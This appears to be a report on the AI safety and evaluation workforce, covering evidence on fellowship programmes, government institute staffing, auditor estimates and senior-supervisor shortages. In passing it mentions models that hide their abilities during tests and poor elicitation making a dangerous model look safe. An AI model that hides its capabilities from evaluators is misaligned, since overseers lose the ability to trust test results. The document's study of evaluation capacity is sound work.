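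In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 programmes had published and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has published no report to support this. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work, does give the numbers behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni). BlueDot says that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or give the number of graduates.

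None of the 17 had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. This is a much bigger gap than the missing response rates, because even a perfect count of where graduates work would not show whether the programme led to those jobs.

### How many would have entered the field anyway?

People who get into selective fellowships are talented and already interested in AI safety, and many would have found work in it without help. In an earlier survey by MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part even without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field by another route.

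Here is how this can distort a placement rate. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 80 of them enter the field. Another 100 people just missed getting in and are otherwise very similar, and 50 of them enter the field too. The 50 is an invented number, because no programme has measured it. The counterfactual effect of the fellowship is then

80% − 50% = 30 percentage points.

Of the 80 fellows who entered the field, 50 would have done so anyway and the programme is responsible for the other 30. At MATS's $40,800 per additional fellow, the cost is $51,000 per fellow who enters the field, but $136,000 per fellow who enters because of the programme. If 70 of the near-misses had entered the field, the effect would be only 10 percentage points and the second figure would rise to $408,000.

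BlueDot tried to estimate how many people its 2022 alignment course had brought into AI safety work. Of the 342 people offered places, 18 already worked in the field when they applied, and 123, more than a third, did by early 2024. But most of the newcomers had said in their applications that they already wanted to work in the field. The organisers thought the course had been decisive for most of a group of only 20 people, about 6% of those offered places. They based this estimate on their own reading of applications and an alumni survey, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

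Training can also get someone into a job without adding a person to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that the employer might otherwise have hired somebody equally good. If an evaluator has money for three juniors and already has five strong candidates, training a sixth changes who gets the jobs and may slightly improve the quality of the hires, but the evaluator still employs three people. A fellowship adds most to the field when the employer would otherwise have left the post empty. She suggests asking employers, which is difficult because they would have to judge who else they might have found.

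Kidd objects that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into the field faster, and that counting who gets hired misses some of its benefits. In a survey of alumni from about two years earlier, 10% said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers. If speed is the aim, a study should measure how long people take to find their first job as well as whether they find one.

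### Measuring the effect with near-misses

The natural way to replace the invented 50% is to follow up people whom a programme only just rejected. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, which relies on the cut-off score that selection processes often have. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are usually very similar, but only those above it get the training. If the share who enter the field jumps at the cut-off, the programme probably caused the jump.

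She would measure whether applicants were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Most of this information is public, so researchers could look up both groups on LinkedIn instead of sending a survey. They could use scores that programmes already hold, if they handled applicants' consent and privacy properly. Ideally, whoever classifies the jobs wouldn't know who had attended the programme. Most cohorts are too small for a precise result, so she would combine data from several programmes.

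MATS would need a modified version. Its clearest cut-off is the score that sends about 600 applicants on to the mentors, but mentors almost never choose people who only just pass it, so applicants just above and just below the line mostly get no fellowship. A better comparison would be between the 120 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list, excluding any who later got a place. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second entered the field, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 44. One cohort could therefore reveal a large effect, but an effect of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

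Many applicants who are narrowly rejected will join another fellowship, or the same one the next year, so the study would show how much better MATS is than the next-best option and understate how much it helps compared with no programme. The study would also measure the effect only on people near the cut-off, who may not be typical. If most of a programme's value comes from its three best participants, as some organisers believe, comparing the weakest people admitted with the strongest people rejected will miss that value.

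Apollo Research, one of the three evaluators in the 2025 recount, is an example of that kind of value. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it almost certainly would not have happened without MATS, although his recollection is not a controlled comparison either. One new evaluator employing 19 people could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

Admitting people by lottery from a pool of strong applicants would give the clearest answer, since only chance would determine who got in. MATS is reluctant to do this because it depends on volunteer mentors who want to choose their own fellows. A retrospective study is more practical because it wouldn't affect admissions and most of the data already exists.

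### Short programmes and degrees

Most people on these programmes already have a degree or are working towards one. All 26 participants in ARENA's summer 2026 course did or were, and 12 had or were doing a doctorate. Such participants are choosing between a short course and going straight to a job, or between a fellowship and several more years at university.

Evidence from commercial coding bootcamps would transfer poorly to AI safety programmes. The main economic question about bootcamps is whether a few months of training can replace a computing degree for someone who wants an ordinary software job. Their graduates' wages and hiring rates might help an employer decide whether to hire programmers without degrees, but would be little help in choosing between a neuroscientist who has spent five weeks at ARENA and someone with a new doctorate in machine learning. AI safety programmes are also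 far more selective, so their graduates might do well even if the teaching added nothing.

The table below shows costs to the person or organisation that pays, and its entries for depth and hiring value are rough judgements.

| Route | Time | Cost | Mathematics and experimental method | Supervised research | Value to employers | Jobs it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory course (BlueDot) | Several weeks, part-time | £440 per student in 2022 | Very little | None | Shows interest | Mainly a step to further training |
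| Bootcamp (ARENA) | Five weeks | Roughly £7,500 to £9,700 | Practical machine learning, with the mathematics assumed | About a week | Shows coding ability and commitment | Building and running tests |
| Part-time project (SPAR) | About three months | Low, with no housing or office | Whatever the project needs | Three months, part-time | A first piece of research and perhaps a reference | Research assistance, or entry to a fellowship |
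| Fellowship (MATS, LASR Labs, Astra) | Three to six months, sometimes with an extension | $40,800 per additional fellow at MATS | Deep in one narrow area | Most of the programme | High if the employer trusts the mentor | Elicitation experiments and junior research |
| Master's degree | One or two years | Fees and living costs, often paid by the student | Broad, with formal teaching and exams | A few months for a thesis | A recognised qualification | Engineering and assurance, and some government posts |
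| Doctorate | Five or six years | Stipend and tuition, usually paid by a university or grant | Deepest | Several years | High for research posts | Designing evaluations, interpreting results and academic research |

The best argument for short programmes is their speed. ARENA opened applications for its May 2026 course in late February, and the course finished in June. A funder who noticed a shortage of people who can build tests could have more of them within about four months. Short courses can also update their content quickly. Between its January and May courses, ARENA added a chapter on alignment research and new exercises on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. By the time a new doctoral student graduates, the most useful skills may well have changed.

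Fellowships are also a good way to get references. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. They gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or hearing about one from a colleague they trusted. Academic references counted for much less because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni said the programme had helped them with research or technical skills. But a good part of what alumni gained was a way to prove themselves to employers: 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

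A fellowship lets somebody reliable watch a candidate work, which is useful to an employer who needs to avoid a bad hire. If that is the main benefit, the case for fellowships as training is weaker, and a much shorter trial might do nearly as well. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

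Other employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish a researcher who can work independently from one who does well only under close supervision. A 12-week fellow usually starts with a mentor who has already chosen a promising question and can step in when the experiments go wrong, whereas a doctoral student has several years to choose bad questions, abandon them and find better ones. The ability to work independently matters particularly for people who will design evaluations and interpret the results, and it matters more when an employer has few senior people to supervise new staff.

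Degrees also have an advantage in teaching mathematics and experimental method. Some ARENA participants wanted to know more about statistical significance, a subject that a doctoral programme can teach for a whole term. A fellow can learn the statistics that one project requires, but may be stuck when the next project needs something different. This might never matter to someone who mainly maintains test software, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to interpret results as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol.

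A fellowship followed by a long extension can provide some of what a doctorate does. With the maximum extension, a MATS fellow gets about 15 months of supported research, which is far shorter than a doctorate but long enough to finish one project and choose another. MATS has also created a residency of 6 to 24 months for people who want to pursue their own, largely independent research, with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year. It will take up to 30 residents a year, compared with about 120 fellows in a single cohort.

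## 2023 to 2025: governments and assurance firms estimate the staff they need

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. The European Commission opened its AI Office in June 2024 to enforce the EU's new AI Act. All three had to compete with AI companies for staff. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, noted that the UK and US institutes had made hiring from leading AI companies a performance target, and it called talent the "number one bottleneck" for the AI Office.

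| Date | UK institute | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | 23 new researchers since October 2023 | Not yet open |
| Rest of 2024 | Over 30 technical staff | More than 140 staff planned |
| Early 2025 | Over 150 staff in total | About 85 staff |
| Rest of 2025 | No figure | More than 100, then more than 125 |
| 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | More than 140 |

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, grew fastest. It said in its *Third progress report* that 23 researchers had joined since October 2023, and a page on its website, probably from 2024, gives a total of more than 30 technical staff. The more recent figure of over 100 technical staff is more than twice the 50 FTEs in the 2025 recount of the field, so the recount was either too low or soon out of date. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who was arguing for a bigger AI Office, put the institute's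 total at 150, which presumably includes policy and operations staff.

The AI Office took about two years to reach the size it had planned for its first day. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to start with more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Some months later Voss counted about 85, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act. The office had more than 100 experts by its first anniversary, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and the European Commission later put the number at more than 125. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds the year before and wanted another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In 2026 the Commission was still saying "more than 140",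 so either the hiring fell short or other people left.

Most staff at the European Commission's AI Office do not test models. The office also has units for robotics, innovation and health. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the AI safety unit at just over 40 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In August 2026 the safety and compliance units together had 71 staff, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

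The US institute's staff are harder to count. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by the end of September 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the UK total was still about 150, CAISI had fewer than 50.

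### What happened to the American institute

In February 2025 the US institute looked likely to lose most of its staff. Axios (2025), in *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, reported that all probationary employees at NIST, the agency that houses the institute, expected to be dismissed, and that this would gut the institute. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so a new organisation has many of them. Fortune (2025) reported that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff would lose their jobs, and Lawfare gave the planned number as 497. By comparison, the Biden administration's drive to recruit AI experts across the federal government had hired 250 people by October 2024.

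On 3 March NIST dismissed only 73 probationary staff, about 15% of the number planned. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidise chip manufacturing, and none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute therefore kept its evaluators in that round, but the threat probably made recruiting harder, because anyone leaving a company for a government job now had to consider the chance of losing it within months.

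The centre's later troubles had more to do with leadership and money. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a "tiny" division that has lost staff, lacks a permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

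The centre had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, and a loan from a government technology fund added about $5 million. At $250,000 a person, the $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute's budget is about $80 million. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do the tasks in the government's own AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks the budget should be closer to $100 million, but his bill provides $20 million.

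### Shortage of candidates or shortage of posts?

In 2026, the US agency NIST advertised for people to evaluate AI systems in a vacancy notice titled *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. It was hiring under a rule for occupations in which NIST "has a severe shortage of candidates". The rule speeds up hiring because the agency can skip ranking the applicants and does not have to give preference to military veterans. The quoted phrase covers whole occupations, so it does not measure how many people can evaluate AI. By 30 September, the careers page of NIST (2026) said the Frontier Assessment team was not hiring.

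Government pay makes recruiting difficult. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scale at about $250,000. Even METR, a non-profit, offers its technical staff more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted money to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

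The UK's experience suggests that a government with enough money can find the staff it needs. The UK institute grew from a few dozen technical staff to more than 100 in about two years, and its recruiters call it the "largest and best-funded" team of its kind. The comparison is imperfect because London has its own supply of AI researchers and the two governments have different hiring rules. At least one research post at the US centre was open only to US citizens, which excludes most computing postdocs at American universities. Still, the US centre was short of money for most of this period, so it needed a larger budget first. Training another hundred evaluators would have helped it little because it wasn't hiring.

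None of the three bodies appears to publish the share of its staff who are junior or on loan from other employers, but the terms of their jobs give some clues. For the lower of the two grades in the US notice, applicants needed a year of specialised experience at a fairly senior federal level, and no degree could substitute for it. Unpaid experience counted, so research done during a doctorate or fellowship might qualify, but coursework alone would not. The appointment could be extended for up to four years. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers guest researcher places and collaborations with non-profits. In Brussels, the European Commission's (2026) call for its two enforcement units offers one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total.

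The UK institute's published profiles emphasise senior people. Its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute also takes some people from fellowships, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists it among the destinations of GovAI alumni.

### How many auditors would a government need?

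The most detailed estimate comes from Stein and colleagues, who first published their paper in July 2024 and last revised it in August 2025. They looked at nine existing auditing systems. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

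Governments did more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and checking a company's claims was expensive. They also did more in industries with few large firms. Private auditors did most of the work, under public supervision, where the risks were lower and there was a lot to audit, as with company accounts. Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms could handle standard benchmark tests and most audits of governance and security.

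To estimate the staff required, they counted the public employees who do the auditing in each industry, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied by the revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. If F is the number of audit staff and R is revenue in billions of dollars, the estimate for AI is

25 × F/R.

Aviation, for example, has 1,822 audit staff and revenue of $63 billion, which gives about 720 staff for AI. The ranges in the last column are the source's own.

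| US auditing system | Public audit staff (FTE) | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600 to 900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.6 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100 to 200 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.24 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.19 | Under 30 |
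| Company accounts | 2 | About 0 | Under 30 |

The answer therefore depends on which industry AI most resembles. Stein and colleagues think AI belongs near the top of the table if its risks stay high and uncertain and a few firms continue to dominate. A jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU would then need hundreds of full-time auditors. Most would have to be technical specialists, who make up 70 to 90% of the equivalent staff in aviation and medical devices.

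They describe these figures as a first, simplistic estimate, and some of the inputs are rough. Where an agency didn't publish how many people worked on audits, they divided its staff equally among its listed tasks. The nuclear figure is the least reliable. They divided staff by the $0.36 billion they estimate American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, whereas for aviation they used aircraft sales. Using nuclear power revenue would have given a far smaller number. There also seems to be an arithmetic error, because 36 staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 staff per billion dollars, but their table lists 66.7.

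A bigger problem is that the method bases the number of auditors on AI revenue, which mostly measures how many people pay to use the models. Revenue has grown greatly since 2024, and if it reached $100 billion, the method would give about 650 auditors on the medical-device ratio and 2,900 on the aviation ratio. But testing a model for help with biological weapons takes about the same work whether the model has ten million customers or a billion. The amount of testing needed depends on how many advanced models developers release, how many threats each could pose and how hard each threat is to test. Some of these have risen too, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates, but there's no reason to expect them to rise in line with sales. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry may not track the demand for audits.

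Their second method used a worksheet instead of revenue. They sent it to specialists in AI auditing and got 11 replies: three from AI companies, three from regulators' audit teams, two from universities and three from non-profits. Respondents estimated how many people were needed to audit a single model, or a major update to one, both at the time and in one to three years if the risks proved high. In the high-risk case, running automated benchmarks would still take only one to three people for a week. Four other kinds of work would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: red-teaming by experts, drawing out dangerous capabilities and tendencies, studying how people use the model, and studying its effects on society. The current figure for the studies of human use was fewer than five people.

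Those four kinds of testing add up to 40 to 400 person-months per model, or about 3 to 33 FTEs over a year. A government that audited ten models a year would need between 33 and 333 people for this part of the work. "Hundreds" is therefore plausible but at the high end, and the tenfold range in the inputs makes it a weak basis for a hiring plan. Audits also come in bursts, so Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare staff or a pool of accredited outside experts. If all four kinds of testing had to happen in the month before a release, one model could occupy as many as 400 people.

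Their assumption that each threat, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, needs up to a dozen auditors to collect evidence is easier to use. With 12 auditors per threat, examining five threats at once would take 60 people. The AI Office's safety unit could cover three threats if it did nothing else.

By either method, the US centre is far too small for the role Stein and colleagues have in mind, and the AI Office probably is too. The UK institute comes closest, but it has no legal power to audit anyone. Both methods estimate how many people governments ought to employ, and no government has budgeted for hundreds of auditors. Under the five-input test, the estimates show a shortage of funded posts, but not whether enough qualified people would apply if the posts existed.

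*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more pessimistic about governments, arguing that most struggle to build and keep this expertise at scale. It favours private auditors with public oversight, as does one US bill drafted in 2026. That would move the jobs to organisations that can pay more, but those organisations would recruit from the same group of people.

### The UK's assurance workforce

Britain already has a large private industry that checks AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counts more than 524 companies in the market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, or about 24 per company. It values the industry at £1.01 billion in 2024 and projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. It also estimates that there are 161 "UK-based assurance firms" but does not explain how this figure relates to the 524. Independent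 providers, which check other companies' systems, make up a fairly small part of the market.

Assurance firms told the government that they struggled to attract and keep people with the right mix of skills, which can include machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Smaller firms found it hardest. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that all AI auditors need to know about risks, regulation and the sector they work in, while those who assess the technology need a much deeper knowledge of AI. Firms train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Certificates exist, but it's hard to tell how good they are, and no organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation body issues one.

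This suggests a skills mismatch, but only weakly, because the roadmap relies on what firms said and gives no figures for vacancies, pay offers or how many applicants fail a test. It also lists obstacles that training would not remove: clients often refuse to share the information an assurer needs, and investors have little incentive to fund new testing methods.

The government isn't sure that more courses are necessary, and plans to define the job first. A consortium of professional bodies and standards organisations, led by a partner yet to be chosen, would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and a map of the information assurers need from clients. Once the framework was complete, the government would check which courses already existed and decide whether to fund more. Professional certification or registration would come later, perhaps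 starting with auditors. The main model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security.

It is unclear whether the consortium had completed any of these tasks by late 2026. The one-year timetable starts when the consortium forms, so a framework finished more than a year after the roadmap appeared could still be on schedule. A separate £11 million fund for new assurance methods was due to open to applications in spring 2026. It might create some technical jobs sooner than the framework does.

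### Why assurance staff can't simply test advanced models

A workforce of 12,500 is far larger than the UK institute's technical staff of about 100, but most assurance work starts from a requirement that somebody else has written. An assurer might check whether a recruitment tool treats men and women equally, whether a bank has documented its models properly, or whether a company's management of AI meets an international standard. Someone with experience in auditing, law or data science can learn to do this well.

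A person evaluating the most capable models usually has no such requirement to check against, and has to do the threat modelling, task design and elicitation themselves. An experienced assurer might write an excellent report on a test without noticing that poor elicitation had made a dangerous model look safe. The government makes a similar distinction in the roadmap, describing the institute's work as focused on security risks from advanced AI rather than assurance across the whole industry.

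The labour markets also differ. Stein and colleagues compared salaries for similar private-sector jobs in 2024 as a rough measure of how specialised each kind of auditor is. A financial accountant earned $85,000 to $95,000, a cybersecurity analyst about $120,000 and a deep-learning engineer $150,000 to $182,000. An assurance firm that pays accountants' wages will not attract many engineers. Even if it did, it might not get the access it needed, because developers restrict who can examine unreleased models. Stein and colleagues think that people who test the internal workings of highly capable models should have security clearances.

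Some assurance workers have skills that carry over to AI evaluation and security. Corporate governance auditors could check whether an AI developer follows its own safety procedures, and penetration testers could test its security. Stein and colleagues recommend private firms for much of this work. It would make a difference if even a small number of assurance workers moved into the field, since 1% of the UK's assurance workforce is 125 people, about as many as the 2025 recount found in all the organisations it classed under evaluation and AI security. But those who move into testing dangerous capabilities would still need to learn elicitation and threat modelling, and would probably need an experienced evaluator to teach them.

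## 2024 to 2026: employers report too few senior people to supervise juniors

Employers increasingly say they have too few people who can teach newcomers elicitation and threat modelling. The main evidence comes from MATS, which interviewed people across AI safety in early 2024 and again in late 2025. Both studies cover more than evaluation, and neither reports evaluators' answers separately.

### Two rounds of interviews

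For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders, policy experts, strategists and social scientists. They promised all the interviewees anonymity.

They divided researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects. If a team wanted to find out whether a model hides its abilities during tests, a Connector might invent the method, Iterators would run the experiments, and an Amplifier would keep the project on schedule.

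| Type of employer or work | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's idea, so they had little use for another Connector. They rarely had the money for a manager, but began to need managers as they approached 20 staff. Funders of independent researchers thought they had plenty of talented applicants and wanted more of them to work on established lines of research. Many inexperienced would-be Connectors were applying to MATS, which decided to favour Iterators.

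For the second study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks and government bodies. Fewer worked in governance than in technical roles. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, although most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI agents took over routine experiments. The new complaint was that organisations had too few senior people to supervise the many able juniors arriving, so they couldn't absorb them even where they had the money to hire.

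The change between the two studies is smaller than it looks. yams and colleagues set out to test the already common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders, and found it partly true, mostly at mid-sized organisations. In the online discussion of the study, one of them said many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The same author thought a shortage of managers held these teams back more than a shortage of money did. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, replied that managers were the team's most important hires and that its growth would probably depend on finding them.

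Some teams were already short of supervisors by spring 2024. The problem may have spread by late 2025, or MATS may have happened to interview more people who had it. Teichman describes his study as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 raised the problem.

### How the shortage could sustain itself

A senior researcher has to check a junior's experiments, notice suspiciously good results and stop unpromising projects. A senior who supervises too many juniors starts to miss problems. An employer whose seniors are already overstretched will look for people who need very little supervision, usually those with experience.

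The hiring managers who spoke to MATS rely heavily on references from people they trust, because it is hard to judge from a CV or an interview whether someone can work independently. This puts capable people at a serious disadvantage if they have never worked with anyone the employer knows. When employers turn away juniors because nobody has time to train them, the field has fewer senior people a few years later.

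Other employers described similar preferences to the course provider BlueDot Impact for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications said their main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead a piece of work and who cared about the risks from AI. They wanted new staff to provide supervision from the start, and the sample profile for an engineer, even one with no management duties, includes knowing how to help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. Rodriguez reported the same difficulty on 30 November 2026 in *It's still up to us in 2027*, on the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She said many AI safety groups couldn't grow fast enough because they "can't find the right people", and that they wanted staff who could direct their own work and already understood the field.

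Job advertisements are consistent with this, since few are for junior roles. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June. About four of these (6%) had a title such as "intern" or "fellow" or asked for no more than two years' experience, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

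The evidence on senior jobs is less consistent. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found relatively few advertisements for either entry-level or senior jobs, though 80,000 Hours often heard from employers who wanted very experienced people and might not advertise for them. An employer with little money might also advertise only for experienced people, so such advertisements don't show that the employer lacks people to supervise juniors.

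A simple model shows what would follow if supervision really were the limit. All its numbers are invented. Suppose there are S seniors and each can supervise k juniors. A junior needs T years to become a senior, and a share r of those who get that far stay in the field. If every junior place is full, the number of new seniors each year is

S × k × r / T.

Suppose 100 seniors each supervise three juniors, juniors take three years to become senior, and half of them are retained. There are then 300 junior places, 100 of which open each year, and the field gains 100 × 3 × 0.5 / 3 = 50 seniors a year. It gains the same 50 whether 500 or 2,000 fellowship graduates compete for the 100 places, but with 2,000, 1,900 people go without a place.

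| Change to the model | Juniors hired each year | New seniors each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 100 | 50 |
| Twice as many fellows graduate | 100 | 50 |
| Each senior supervises four juniors | 133 | 67 |
| Training takes two years | 150 | 75 |
| Four juniors and two years | 200 | 100 |
| Three quarters of trained juniors stay | 100 | 75 |
| Each senior supervises only one junior | 33 | 17 |

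The last row represents an employer's caution. If seniors could each supervise three juniors but employers allow them only one, the supply of future seniors falls by two thirds. An individual employer may still be right to be cautious, because it bears the whole cost of a bad hire, while a junior it trains may well leave for another employer.

The changes also take effect at different speeds. If every senior took on a fourth junior tomorrow, the first extra seniors would appear in three years. Shortening training would help sooner because it also speeds up juniors who are partway through. Keeping more juniors who are about to finish would help within a year.

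So far the model holds the number of supervisors at 100. If new seniors also supervise three juniors each and nobody leaves, there are 250 seniors after three years. In the fourth year, the first of the larger intakes produces another 125. A shortage of supervisors would therefore slow the field's growth without capping its size, if funding kept up. The number of junior posts would have to rise from 300 to 750 over the first three years, and money could easily become the tighter limit.

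Real supervision ratios vary. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, an essay by someone who has managed fellowship research groups, describes one mentor for three or four juniors, close to the model's figure. In the discussion of the 2024 study, the author from MATS estimated that hiring one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. With five juniors per senior, the model gives 83 new seniors a year instead of 50.

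The model probably underestimates the value of fellowships. With more graduates to choose from, employers can pick juniors who learn faster or need less attention, which shortens training or lets each senior supervise more people. A good fellowship also does some of the training before the employer starts paying for it. These benefits shrink as the number of graduates grows, since an employer choosing 100 people from 2,000 gains less from another 500 graduates than an employer choosing 100 from 200.

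The model also assumes that all seniors start as juniors in the field. If 20 experienced people a year came in from elsewhere, the total would rise from 50 to 70, slightly more than if every senior took on a fourth junior, and they would be available immediately. Funders are trying to recruit such people. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a search for founders of new organisations, with staff at leading AI companies as an especially promising source. Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These newcomers would still have to learn the field, but they wouldn't need three years of research training.

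### Research managers and operations staff

Senior people could supervise more juniors if someone else did part of the supervision, as research managers do at MATS. By default, a fellow and mentor there meet for 30 minutes a week to discuss the research, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*, by someone who has worked as a research manager. The research manager helps with nearly everything else, including goals, career plans, conflicts with colleagues and sleep. A mentor with four fellows might therefore spend only two hours a week meeting with them. An employer probably needs more of a senior person's time than that, because it is responsible for the results.

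MATS has a rough estimate of what a research manager adds. On average, fellows think they get 18% more done because of theirs. With about six fellows per manager, the gain is

6 × 0.18 = 1.08,

or roughly the output of one extra fellow. Daniel Filan, the senior research manager who made this calculation, considers it plausible but not obvious that the numbers can bear that weight. Fellows are guessing at how productive they would have been alone, and one former fellow put the gain at more than 100%. Even so, an extra fellow would need a mentor, and a research manager doesn't.

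Research managers seem to be hard to find. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) calls the shortage a "substantial bottleneck" and explains, plausibly, that people who care about AI safety research usually want to do it themselves. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that the field gives managers less status than researchers and often pays leaders no better than researchers, whereas people in most companies compete to be in charge.

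Sources disagree about who can be a research manager. 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches can be excellent at it, while MATS wants its managers to have research experience and relevant technical knowledge. MATS has hired people with long careers elsewhere. *About my Job* is by a MATS research manager who previously spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. Another spent 12 years at Google studying how people use its products, though he also has a neuroscience doctorate and had done some AI safety research of his own.

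A research manager without deep technical knowledge could help an evaluation team plan its work and notice when somebody is stuck. A senior evaluator would still have to decide whether the team has tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. If these judgements take up most of a supervisor's time, hiring research managers will help less than the MATS figure suggests.

Employers also report a shortage of operations staff and other generalists, people who run programmes, recruit, manage money or lead organisations. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which both run AI safety programmes, called generalists the field's binding constraint. They reported that advertisements for research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while those for other jobs may attract hundreds of applications but no more than five people with the commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general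 competence the employer wants. By their count, about seven fellowships train people for this work and are expected to produce around 300 graduates in 2026, a small fraction of the number leaving research fellowships.

Not having a head of operations can also delay research hiring, because someone has to run recruitment and set up the systems a bigger team needs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws partly on five interviews with senior operations professionals, finds that people who can fill this role are particularly scarce. Employers mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the organisation's mission.

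Resolution, a new AI safety research organisation, is an extreme case. It appealed for a chief operating officer in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, a blog post from August 2026. In its first couple of months, Resolution had raised $160 million and grown to nearly 30 staff, partly through a merger. One example it gave of suitable experience was growing a research non-profit from 20 people to 200. Very few people have done that, and lack of money clearly wasn't the obstacle. But Resolution had managed its own growth so far without a permanent head of operations.

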